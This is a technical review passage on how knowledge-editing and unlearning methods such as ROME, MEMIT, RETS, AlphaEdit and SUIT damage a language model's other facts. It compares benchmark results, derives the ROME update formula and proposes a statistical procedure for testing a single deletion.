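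Cohen and colleagues dropped both failed edits and questions that the unedited model got wrong. For GPT-2, this left 33% of the questions about random entities and 71% of those about popular ones. They counted an answer as right if any accepted name for the object appeared within the first 20 tokens.

Because of the filter, the unedited model would score 100% on Relation Specificity, so any lower score means the edit damaged some of these facts. On GPT-2, averaged over the three groups, MEND scored 34.4%, ROME 37.6% and MEMIT 39.1%. A single edit therefore disturbed about three in five of the other facts the model had known about the subject.

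Larger models did better only in some cases. For comparison, the table includes in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

| Model and method | Relation Specificity, random entities | Relation Specificity, popular entities | Average of all six criteria, random entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 36.2% | 24.3% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 38.9% | 20.6% | 48.7% |
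| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 50.7% | 50.8% | 58.3% |
| LLaMA 7B, in-context | 69.6% | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, in-context | 61.9% | 74.4% | 81.0% |

Two of the three models with changed weights kept fewer facts about popular entities than about random ones. All these results come from replacing or adding facts in models released between 2019 and 2023, so they don't show how much damage deleting facts would do, or how newer methods perform on newer models.

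Two tests of whether edits preserve a subject's other attributes gave conflicting results on GPT-J. Yao and colleagues obtained 78.9% for ROME and 86.8% for MEMIT, and concluded that edits change only the targeted attribute. Cohen and colleagues, using random entities, measured Relation Specificity of 39.4% for ROME and 39.9% for MEMIT.

Part of the gap may come from scoring. Yao and colleagues define a side effect as a changed prediction, so a question counts as undamaged if the model gives the same wrong answer before and after the edit. The questions also differ, and nobody has run both sets under one scoring rule. Even by the higher figures, ROME changes about one in five answers that should have stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that edits affect only their target.

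Scores from these benchmarks aren't comparable with one another, since even an unchanged model gets different results on them:

| Test | Example, if an edit moves the Louvre to Rome | The model passes if | Score of an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | city of the Musée d'Orsay | "Paris" is likelier than "Rome" | 78% (GPT-2 XL), 83% (GPT-J) |
| CounterFact+ | the same, after "The Louvre is in Rome" | "Paris" is likelier than "Rome" | 52% (GPT-2 XL), 63% (GPT-J) |
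| Other attributes (Yao and colleagues) | opening year of the Louvre | the prediction is the same as before | 100% |
| Relation Specificity (RippleEdits) | opening year of the Louvre | the right year appears, as it did before | 100% |

### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

In RippleEdits, ripple effects are changes that should follow from an edit. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, for example, the model should stop placing it in France. RippleBench, a later benchmark for unlearning, uses the term for unwanted spread to nearby topics. Whether a method that "reduces ripple effects" is an improvement therefore depends on which benchmark the claim refers to.

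The difference also affects how to read an overall RippleEdits score, which is the equally weighted average of four criteria that reward changes to other answers and two that reward keeping them. A fall of 30 points in Relation Specificity lowers the average by only 5, and a gain of 30 points on any other criterion would cancel it. MEMIT's edits to popular entities in GPT-2 averaged 49.6%, with 100% on both Subject Aliasing and Preservation but 24.3% on Relation Specificity. The model had therefore lost three quarters of what it knew about the subjects' other relations, which isn't visible in the average.

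Most of the criteria that count change as success don't apply to deletion, because there is no new object that would require other facts to change. Only Subject Aliasing applies directly, as a check that the model has also lost the fact under the subject's other names. Evaluations should report Relation Specificity separately.

### What a wrong answer can mean

Suppose the model used to give 1793 as the year the Louvre opened and no longer does. It may refuse, give another year, or produce something unrelated. These failures suggest different problems.

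Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failed questions for each combination of model and method into three types. "No effect" means the model gave the object from before the edit, "abstaining" means it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and "noise" means it gave a wrong object or unrelated text.

| Model and method | No effect | Abstaining | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
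| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, in-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, in-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA 7B, in-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

The sample covers all six criteria, so these shares don't apply directly to lost same-subject facts. "No effect" means giving the old object, which is a failure only when the answer should have changed. For a fact that should stay, the possible failures are abstaining and noise.

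For facts that share a subject or relation with the changed fact, it helps to split noise further by the kind of output. When the model gives a Britain-related word as the name of Marco Reus's wife after an edit to his citizenship, the new object has leaked into another relation. A random wrong name suggests more general damage. If a deletion trains the model to refuse, refusals on other questions about the same subject suggest that it has learned to refuse whenever the subject comes up.

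A model can also fail a question without having lost the fact. In-context editing doesn't change the weights, so it can't erase anything, yet models edited this way still failed on 22 to 38% of the same-subject facts in the results above. A change to the weights can likewise stop a model from recalling a fact without erasing it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied blocking while teaching models new facts rather than deleting or replacing existing ones. They first trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 fictitious people, with each group's answers (cities, employers and so on) drawn from a different half of the possible answers. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

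Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and later declined slowly. At the lowest point, the model answered 12% of the questions about the first group correctly. But for 86% of all the questions about that group, the right answer still ranked first among the answers from its own half. The model had become biased towards answers from the other half, but it could still tell the first group's facts apart.

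This happened because every new fact pushed the model towards the second half of the answers. The model handles all questions about the same relation, such as hometowns, similarly, so the push affected old facts as well as new ones. As the model learned the new facts individually, the shared push began to interfere with them, and training reversed it.

Palit and colleagues checked this by splitting the change in the model's raw scores for the possible answers (its logits). If $z_a(t)$ is the vector of scores for old fact $a$ after $t$ training steps,

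$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

where $c(t)$ is the average change over old facts with the same relation and $v_a(t)$ is what remains for that fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was no collapse to reverse, only a slow and steady loss.

They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, using CounterFact facts that it already knew. Training on 250 invented people lowered recall of these facts from 87% to 28% after 80 steps, and recall had recovered only to 38% by step 400. They then removed the largest component (the top singular direction) of the total change to each weight matrix. This raised recall to 77% at step 80 and 70% at step 400, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. When they trained on real products instead of invented people,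 recall did not recover during training and was 55% at step 400, but removing the largest component raised it to 79%.

Unlearning that trains a model towards one kind of refusal also pushes many answers in the same direction, so it could block neighbouring facts in the same way, though nobody has yet shown that it does. The same tests can be used here, with some care. Subtracting the average change only makes sense when the questions have varied answers. If every answer is "Paris", as with CounterFact's neighbours, a drop in "Paris" is the average change, and subtracting it hides any loss. Removing the largest component can't test ROME, because ROME's change to its weight matrix has only one component, and removing it undoes the edit.

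A user who asks when the Louvre opened won't get the answer whether that fact was erased or only blocked. But a developer may be able to restore a neighbouring fact that was only blocked, and a target fact that was only blocked may return without anyone intending it.

*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (Schessl, 2026), a single-author note from July, reports such a return after actual removals. Schessl used AI Engram, a method that uses a few sentences about a concept to work out which part of the weights to subtract. He removed three facts in turn from each of three small models: that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the pancreas makes insulin. After each removal, he measured the model's loss on the answers in nats, where a loss of $L$ corresponds to a probability of $e^{-L}$ per token.

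Removing the Eiffel Tower fact from Qwen2-0.5B raised the loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91. The loss then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 after the other two facts were removed. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss rose and then fell from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin fact was removed. The third model, TinyLlama, had barely learned the fact to begin with, and the later changes in its loss were small.

Schessl concludes that a model can pass a deletion check and then partly restore the fact after its next edit. The direction of the change supports this conclusion, but the model was still very unlikely to answer "Paris". A loss of 4.85 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.8% per token, compared with 95% before any removal. The study also covers only six facts, without repeated runs or uncertainty intervals.

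When Schessl removed the Eiffel Tower fact from Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the Louvre's city rose by 1.57 nats, which cuts the probability of the right answer to about a fifth. The loss on the insulin fact hardly changed. In Qwen2-0.5B the damage was much larger and didn't follow similarity, since the Colosseum fact was damaged more than the Louvre one. The order of removal also mattered when Schessl removed both the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts from Qwen3-0.6B. The loss on the untargeted Colosseum fact was 0.85 nats in one order and 6.50 in the other.

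A test result applies only to the model as it was when tested. Yao and colleagues note that researchers usually undo each edit before testing the next, whereas a deployed model accumulates edits. In their tests, ROME still performed well after 10 successive edits but had degraded after 100.

### A test for one removal

The procedure below checks which other facts a model lost when its knowledge of which city the Louvre is in was deleted. It combines the parts of the benchmarks that apply to deletion.

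1. Write at least 30 candidate questions about same-subject facts and 30 about same-relation facts, each in two wordings. Leave out entailed facts and any whose answer contains "Paris". Half of the same-relation questions are an exception to the rule about "Paris": they should concern other museums there, and the other half museums in other cities.
2. Put the questions to the unchanged model, always taking its most probable next token so that the answers are repeatable. Keep 20 from each group that it answers correctly in both wordings. Requiring both makes it less likely that a lucky guess counts as knowledge.
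3. Delete the fact and check that it is gone, including when the question is reworded or uses another name for the museum. If it isn't gone, report that first, because a method that does nothing also damages nothing.
4. Put the same 40 questions to the changed model, and count a fact as kept only if both wordings still get the right answer. Sort the rest into refusals, answers that show the deletion's replacement text, and other wrong answers.
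5. Repeat the same-relation questions with a neutral sentence about the Louvre in front, such as "The Louvre is a museum". Do this on both models, since the sentence may affect the unchanged one too.
6. For each lost fact, compare the probability of the right answer with those of about 20 others of the same type, such as other years. If the right answer still ranks first, the deletion has probably blocked the fact and not erased it.
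7. Ask some questions about unrelated subjects as well. If those answers have also gone, the problem is general damage to the model.
8. Run the whole test again after any later edit or training.

Suppose the changed model gives these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Questions | Right before | Right after | Kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
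| Same relation | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70–97% |
| Same relation, answer "Paris" | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49–94% |
| Same relation, another city | 10 | 10 | 100% | 72–100% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula. If $\hat{p}$ is the share kept, $n$ the number of questions and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

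The more familiar "plus or minus" formula gives an interval of zero width when a model keeps every tested fact, which wrongly implies that even a 10-question test can rule out any loss.

Suppose that after a deletion, a model fails to answer six of 20 questions about same-subject facts. It refuses four of them but still ranks the right answer first, and it answers the other two wrongly, with the right answer well down the list. A fair summary is that the model kept 70% of the facts, and that the deletion probably blocked another 20% and may have erased the remaining 10%.

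These results do not establish that the deletion hurt same-subject facts more than same-relation ones. The 95% interval for the 20-point difference, calculated by Newcombe's method from the two Wilson intervals, runs from −5 to 43 points, which includes zero. With 80 same-subject questions and the same 70% kept, the interval for that group would narrow from 48–85% to 59–79%. Showing that at least 90% of facts survived would require 35 questions with no losses, since the lower limit with no losses is $n/(n + 3.84)$, where $n$ is the number of questions.

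Twenty good same-subject questions are easy to find for the Louvre but not for an obscure person or company. In RippleEdits, random entities had fewer than four such questions per edit even before the filter. Testers can instead pool questions from many removals, which is also the only way to judge a removal method rather than a single changed model.

Pooling requires a different interval because questions about the same subject tend to fail together. The model recalls their answers through the same vector, so 20 questions about one museum provide less information about a method than one question about each of 20 museums. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole removals. Each of about 1,000 rounds draws removals at random with replacement, keeps all the questions belonging to each, and recomputes the score. The interval is the middle 95% of those scores.

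## How edits aimed at a subject disturb its other facts

ROME replaces a fact by changing a single weight matrix. The formula for that change explains why editing a model to place the Louvre in Rome is more likely to alter its answer about when the Louvre opened than its answer about which city the British Museum is in. The formula is the same when the new object is "unknown", so the reasoning also applies to deletion by editing, although almost all the relevant experiments replaced facts.

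### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME edits the second matrix, $W$, of one MLP in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that stores pairs of key and value vectors. The key $k$ is the list of coefficients from the MLP's first matrix, and the value is the output $Wk$. For a fact about the Louvre, the key is the input to $W$ at the last token of the museum's name, and the value is what the MLP adds to the running vector there.

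To replace a fact, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new object. It then looks for a new matrix $W'$ that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and changes the other stored pairs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ are their values, the problem is

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

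Meng and colleagues assume that the original $W$ is the best fit without the constraint, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. With the constraint, a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers enters, and the condition becomes $W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. The solution is

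$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys. It measures how strongly each pair of coordinates is active together across many keys, without subtracting their averages first. ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change the edit is meant to make to the MLP's output.

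Multiplying the update by any other input $k$ shows what happens to the rest of the model's knowledge:

$$W'k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The edit applies the same change to every input, scaled by the fraction in front. In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix. If the Louvre's key is $(1, 0)$ and another museum's key is $(0.2, 0.98)$, the Louvre's fraction is 1 and the other museum's is 0.2, so the other museum's vector moves a fifth as far towards "Rome".

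The covariance $C$ can reduce that spillover because ROME uses it to give less weight to what the keys of different subjects have in common. Suppose the first coordinate of a key is large for nearly every name, and the second differs from name to name. Let $k_* = (1, 0.5)$ for the Louvre and $k = (1, -0.2)$ for another museum. If $C$ is the identity, the other museum receives a fraction 0.72 of the change made for the Louvre. If $C$ instead has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, because the first coordinate is often active, the fraction drops to zero.

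No choice of $C$ protects the Louvre's other facts. The words after "Louvre" can't affect its vector, so "The Louvre is in the city of" and "The Louvre opened in the year" produce exactly the same key there and receive the same fraction of the change. The key can differ slightly when other words come before the name, as in "The year of opening of the Louvre is". To make the edit hold in any context, ROME averages $k_*$ over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. As a result, questions about the opening year also receive nearly all of the change, however they begin.

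### The penalty that is meant to protect the subject

An answer can receive the whole change and still be correct. Later layers use the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's vector, so an ideal $v_*$ would change only what they extract for the city. How well ROME protects same-subject facts therefore depends on how it chooses $v_*$.

ROME searches for the vector $z$ that minimises

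$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P$ gives the original model's predictions, and $P_z$ gives its predictions when $z$ replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. The first term rewards predicting the new object $o^*$ after the prompt $p$, "The Louvre is in the city of", preceded by various random texts $x_j$. The second term penalizes changes to the model's predictions after $p'$, "The Louvre is a". Meng and colleagues added it to preserve what they call the subject's "essence".

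The penalty covers only the next word after a single prompt. A vector that still leads to "museum" after "The Louvre is a" satisfies it, even if that vector changes what the model says about the opening year or the collection. The first term doesn't distinguish between "Rome" as the answer to one question and a general association between the Louvre and Rome, because both make the target word likely. Later implementations also give the penalty little weight. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) follows earlier work in multiplying it by 0.0625, which is a sixteenth of its weight in the formula above.

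Meng and colleagues' examples include what looks like damage of this kind. They changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, the model wrote that he often collaborated with his wife, Marie Curie, on radiation research. Afterwards, it named his collaborator as "the physician Joseph Lister" and credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues count these texts as evidence that the edit generalises well. That is fair as a test of whether the new field took hold, but Curie could have worked in medicine and still collaborated with his wife. The edit left the physicist Robert Millikan's field unchanged, as the fractions would suggest.

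They also warn that after a successful edit the model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false. A deletion doesn't give the model a false fact about the subject to base such guesses on. If the new object is "unknown", the likelier side effect is that "unknown" becomes a more probable answer to other questions about the subject.

One could extend the penalty from "The Louvre is a" to questions about the facts on the list to keep. This would protect the listed facts, if a single vector can satisfy all of them, but it might not protect the others.

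### When a second edit overwrites the first

If prompts about one subject share a key, two edits to that subject should interfere. Suppose one edit changes the Louvre's city and a second changes its opening year. After the second edit, the new matrix maps the Louvre's key to the second edit's value. The formula for the weights doesn't preserve the first value, which survives only to the extent that the second value happens to contain it.

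*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, S²RKE, to test this, because CounterFact has too few edits per subject (about 1.1). S²RKE has 22,064 edits to 4,503 people, buildings, organisations and other entities, an average of 4.9 per entity. Each edit replaces a true object with a false one.

One study tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, comparing multiple edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a MEMIT variant that also takes attention output into account, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and Knowledge Neurons showed little difference, but they were also less effective at editing in general.

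To check that later edits were responsible, Duan and colleagues compared sequences whose first and last edits concerned the same subject with sequences where they concerned different subjects. The first edit held much less well when the last one shared its subject. They then made pairs of edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and measured the cosine similarity of the two keys. When both edits concerned the same subject, the similarity was close to 1, meaning the keys pointed in nearly the same direction, and the first edit succeeded far less often than in pairs with different subjects.

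Making both edits at once did not solve the problem. MEMIT can edit many facts in one batch by fitting all the new values as closely as possible. If two requests have the same key but need different values, no matrix can produce both, and the closest fit is halfway between them.

In a pilot test with one, two or three edits per subject, the edits held less well as the number per subject rose. The neighbourhood score and the model's general fluency stayed about the same, so someone who checked only those two measures would have missed the interference.

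Duan and colleagues measured the loss of facts that they had just inserted. A fact from pretraining may be harder to dislodge, since the model can store it in several layers and possibly in attention heads, whereas MEMIT writes all its edits into the same few matrices. Their results therefore confirm the shared key but don't show how many of the subject's original facts an edit destroys.

The interference matters when someone deletes several facts about one entity, such as three dangerous methods involving the same virus. If each deletion uses a different replacement text, a later one may undo an earlier one. If they all use "unknown", the new values should be similar and conflict less, but each deletion pushes the same vector further towards "unknown", which is bad for the facts that should stay.

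### Moving the edit from the subject to the relation

Liu and colleagues measured the damage to facts that the model had before the edit. They added questions about the edited subject's other relations to CounterFact, writing several for each of four kinds of subject (people, places, organisations and products) and using only relations that the benchmark doesn't otherwise cover. If $s$ is the edited subject, $o^*$ the new object, $r_2$ another relation and $o_2$ the unedited model's top answer for it, the R-Specificity score is the share of questions for which

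$$P(o_2 \mid s, r_2) > P(o^* \mid s, r_2)$$

An unedited model scores 100% because its own top answers count as correct, whether or not they are true. After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, for example, the model passes if it still gives "1793" a higher probability than "Rome" as the museum's opening year. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J fail this easy test on more than half of the questions after ROME edits, so the new object often becomes more likely than the old answer even where it makes no sense.

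The score also misses some of the damage. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, the model named his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. The test compares "FC Barcelona" only with "Chinese", so that wrong answer can still pass.

Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to the edit's location. Meng and colleagues had tried ROME at each layer and token and found that it worked best at the subject's last token, but none of their scores covered the subject's other relations, so their search could not account for this damage. Liu and colleagues' alternative, RETS, applies the same kind of update at the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "The Louvre is in the city of". It edits a later layer (36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL), by which point information about the relation has accumulated at that token. A question about the Louvre's opening year ends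 with different words, so it has a different key.

This moves the risk to facts that share the same relation. "The Louvre is in the city of" and "The British Museum is in the city of" end in the same words, and their keys at "of" differ only because of what attention has carried over from the subject. Liu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.54 between prompts about different subjects with the same relation, and only 0.39 between rewordings of one fact. The key at this position reflects the prompt's wording more than its subject.

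RETS therefore needs a constraint to confine the edit to its subject. It collects the keys of 20,000 prompts about various subjects in a matrix $K_r$ and replaces $C$ in the update with $C + K_rK_r^\top$. As with the second covariance in the museum example, directions that many subjects share at this token then count for less, so prompts about other subjects receive a smaller fraction of the change.

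The table gives Liu and colleagues' results, in per cent, for single edits that replace a fact. The column for same-relation facts shows CounterFact's neighbourhood score. Liu and colleagues restricted PMET to one layer.

| Model and method | New fact holds | Holds when reworded | Same-relation facts | Same-subject facts (R-Specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
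| GPT-2 XL, FT-L | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 62.3 | 53.1 | 51.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 99.2 | 94.3 | 76.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 13.7 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J, FT-L | 99.6 | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 96.8 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 99.2 |
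| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 99.9 | 98.7 | 79.6 | 55.6 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-J, RETS without constraint | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama-2, no edit | 13.8 | 16.1 | 81.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2, FT-L | 24.2 | 17.0 | 81.6 | 99.7 |
| Llama-2, ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2, RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

ROME hardly affects same-relation facts but does the most damage to same-subject facts. RETS without its constraint does the reverse. On GPT-J, adding the constraint raises the score for same-relation facts from 23.7% to 65.5% and lowers the score for same-subject facts by about 7 points. The constraint also makes the model's writing more repetitive.

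The recovery on same-relation facts may be weaker in practice. The 20,000 prompts for the constraint come from CounterFact, which has only 21,919 edits and also supplies the test, so the constraint may have protected some of the subjects that Liu and colleagues used to test RETS.

FT-L and MEND keep most same-subject facts, but their edits hold for only about half of the reworded questions. An edit tied to one wording is less likely to affect other questions, but it would also be a poor way to delete a fact, since a user could recover the fact by rephrasing the question. FT-L's 99.7% on Llama-2 is even less informative, because the edit itself mostly failed.

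MEMIT does somewhat better than ROME. In a separate test of 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 61.3% on same-subject facts, while RETS scored 79.3%.

These results suggest that deleting the Louvre's city puts other facts at risk wherever the edit is made. An edit at the subject could damage the museum's opening year, while an edit at the relation could damage the cities of other museums. Which is worse depends on which facts need to be kept. RETS has another drawback for deletion, because more than a quarter of its edits to GPT-2 XL failed when the question was reworded.

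### AlphaEdit and SUIT

Two newer methods still edit at the subject's last token but limit the change in other ways. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. As Park and colleagues describe it, the method collects the keys of a large body of knowledge in a matrix $K_0$ and finds the directions in which $K_0K_0^\top$ is close to zero. A matrix $P$ projects onto those directions. If $\Delta$ is the change to the weights before projection, then

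$$\Delta P K_0 \approx 0$$

so the MLP's outputs for the protected keys stay almost the same. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the keys of earlier edits, which should help when the edits concern different subjects.

For a first edit, AlphaEdit's formula simplifies to a form much like ROME's. Compared with the edited subject's key $k_*$, another input $k$ receives the fraction

$$\frac{k_*^\top P k}{k_*^\top P k_*}$$

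The projection $P$ replaces $C^{-1}$. The fraction is close to zero for keys in $K_0$, but it is still 1 for another prompt with the same key as the edited fact. The method can't both protect the Louvre's key and change it, so the projection protects the museum's opening year no more than the covariance did.

SUIT, Park and colleagues' method, keeps AlphaEdit's projection and narrows both the key and the value. For the key, they computed the keys of 10,000 entities and found the directions that contribute most to their combined squared length. Different entities' keys have similar components along these directions, which might encode shared features such as being a proper noun. SUIT removes these directions from $k_*$ before the edit. Park and colleagues set the threshold for how many to remove at 40% of the total squared length for Llama 3 and 60% for the other two models.

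For the value, SUIT confines the change to two directions in the subject's vector $h$. One, $w_1$, makes the new object more likely, and the other, $w_2$, mainly makes the old one less likely. The method roughly swaps the amounts of $h$ along them:

$$\delta' = (h^\top w_2 - h^\top w_1)\,w_1 + (h^\top w_1 - h^\top w_2)\,w_2$$

Park and colleagues found that 24% of an ordinary edit's squared length lies in those two directions. Adding only that part to the subject's vector gave the new object an average probability of 0.67, and adding only the remaining 76% gave it 0.59. Either part alone is nearly enough for the edit to work, so an ordinary edit adds much more to the vector than it needs to, and the excess is also present when the model answers any other question about the subject.

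On CounterFact, SUIT preserved other subjects' facts much better than AlphaEdit. The table shows results after replacing 1,000 facts that each model could state correctly before editing. The first column uses a stricter test that requires the model to produce the right answer, and the second gives the usual neighbourhood score.

| Model and method | Neighbours: gives the right answer | Neighbours: right answer likelier than new object |
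|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 28.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 31.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, SUIT | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 35.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 49.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J, SUIT | 67.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 9.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 43.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SUIT | 72.3% | 95.0% |

After MEMIT edits Qwen2.5, the model passes three quarters of the lenient tests but gives fewer than one in ten of the right answers. SUIT's advantage shrinks as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits to Llama 3, SUIT kept 19.5% of the neighbours' answers by the stricter test, compared with 12.8% for AlphaEdit.

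Almost all of SUIT's gain for neighbouring subjects comes from the narrower key. On Llama 3, the narrower key alone raised the stricter score from AlphaEdit's 31.0% to 74.7%, while the new value alone raised it to 44.6%. This fits the formula, since narrowing the key reduces the fraction of the edit that other subjects receive. Narrowing can't reduce the fraction for questions about the edited subject, because they still have the same key as the target.

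Park and colleagues tested how edits affect the edited subject's other facts. They made 100 single edits to popular entities from RippleEdits, the benchmark whose Relation Specificity score covers facts about the same subject. They don't name the model they edited.

| Method | Subject Aliasing | Preservation | Relation Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| SUIT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
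| MEMIT | 0.131 | 0.074 | 0.220 |

SUIT's large advantage on other subjects does not appear here. AlphaEdit scores 10 points higher, though the difference could be chance. If each method got either all or none of the questions about a subject right, the gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. If the gap is real, one possible cause is that SUIT drops the penalty on "The Louvre is a" and relies on its two directions to limit the damage. A direction that makes "Rome" more likely may do so whatever the question is.

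MEMIT scores 13% on Subject Aliasing and 7% on Preservation in this table, but it had perfect scores on both for popular entities in Cohen and colleagues' tests on GPT-2. Scores this low look more like a broken model or a faulty run than ordinary spillover, so the table is weak evidence that AlphaEdit protects same-subject facts better than MEMIT does. It is better evidence that the newer methods still do a lot of damage, since even AlphaEdit lost about two in five of these facts after a single edit.

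### Whether popular subjects suffer more

*The Curse of Popularity* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the damage depends on how many facts the model knows about an entity. It deleted facts, unlike the other experiments in this section. Because it is hard to establish everything a pretrained model knows, the researchers trained small models from scratch on invented facts.

They created two networks of triples, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. In the Erdős–Rényi graph, every possible link was equally likely, so most entities had a similar number of links, or degree. In the Barabási–Albert graph, degrees followed a power law, as in many real networks, so a few entities had very many links and most had few. Every entity and relation had five names, so that the models had to learn facts and not just strings of words. Models with 6, 12 and 24 layers learned to complete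 about 99% or more of the triples.

Takahashi and colleagues then used ROME to replace the object of one fact with a special entity that stood for "deleted". They measured the damage $I(s)$ from deleting a fact about subject $s$ as the drop in accuracy over all the model's facts, and compared it with the degree of $s$.

| Network and model | Correlation between degree and damage | Average damage (percentage points) | Largest damage (percentage points) |
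|---|---|---|---|
| Similar degrees, 6 layers | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Similar degrees, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Similar degrees, 24 layers | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Power law, 6 layers | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Power law, 12 layers | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Power law, 24 layers | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that deleting facts about popular entities has "catastrophic" side effects. The correlations in the power-law network are strong, but the largest loss is about 1.1 percentage points. They argue that real models store so much knowledge that even a small share of it is a lot.

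A simpler explanation is that popular subjects just have more same-subject facts to lose. Suppose a deletion destroys a fixed share $q$ of the subject's facts and nothing else. If the subject has $n_s$ of the model's $N$ facts, the drop in accuracy is

$$I(s) = q\,\frac{n_s}{N}$$

Damage is then exactly proportional to the number of facts about the subject, even though all subjects are equally fragile. In the network with similar degrees, $n_s$ barely varies, so chance differences between deletions would hide most of the relationship. Both sets of correlations are consistent with this explanation.

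The size of the damage fits as well. With 200 entities, the average entity is the subject of 0.5% of all facts. An average loss of 0.05 to 0.09 percentage points would therefore mean that a deletion destroyed 10 to 18% of the subject's facts, including the deleted one if Takahashi and colleagues counted it. At 18%, the largest loss of 1.13 points would require an entity that is the subject of about 6% of all facts. In a power-law network of this type, the best-connected of 200 entities has roughly $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 7%, of all links, which would be enough if it were the subject of most of them.

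If this explanation is right, the result doesn't carry over to large models in the way Takahashi and colleagues suggest. A model that stores facts about millions of entities would still lose some about the Louvre. These would be a negligible share of the total, but the loss would matter to anyone who asks about the Louvre. Takahashi and colleagues report only the average over all facts, so it's impossible to tell from their data whether the losses fell on the same subject or elsewhere. Counting the two groups separately, and dividing the same-subject losses by the number of facts about that subject, would answer this question.

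Some evidence from edits that replace facts suggests that a subject's popularity may matter beyond the number of facts about it. Relation Specificity measures the share of a subject's other facts that an edit leaves intact, yet it was lower for popular entities than for random ones in two of the three models whose weights Cohen and colleagues edited. The comparison is imperfect because they tested only facts that each model already knew, and these may differ in kind between famous and obscure entities.

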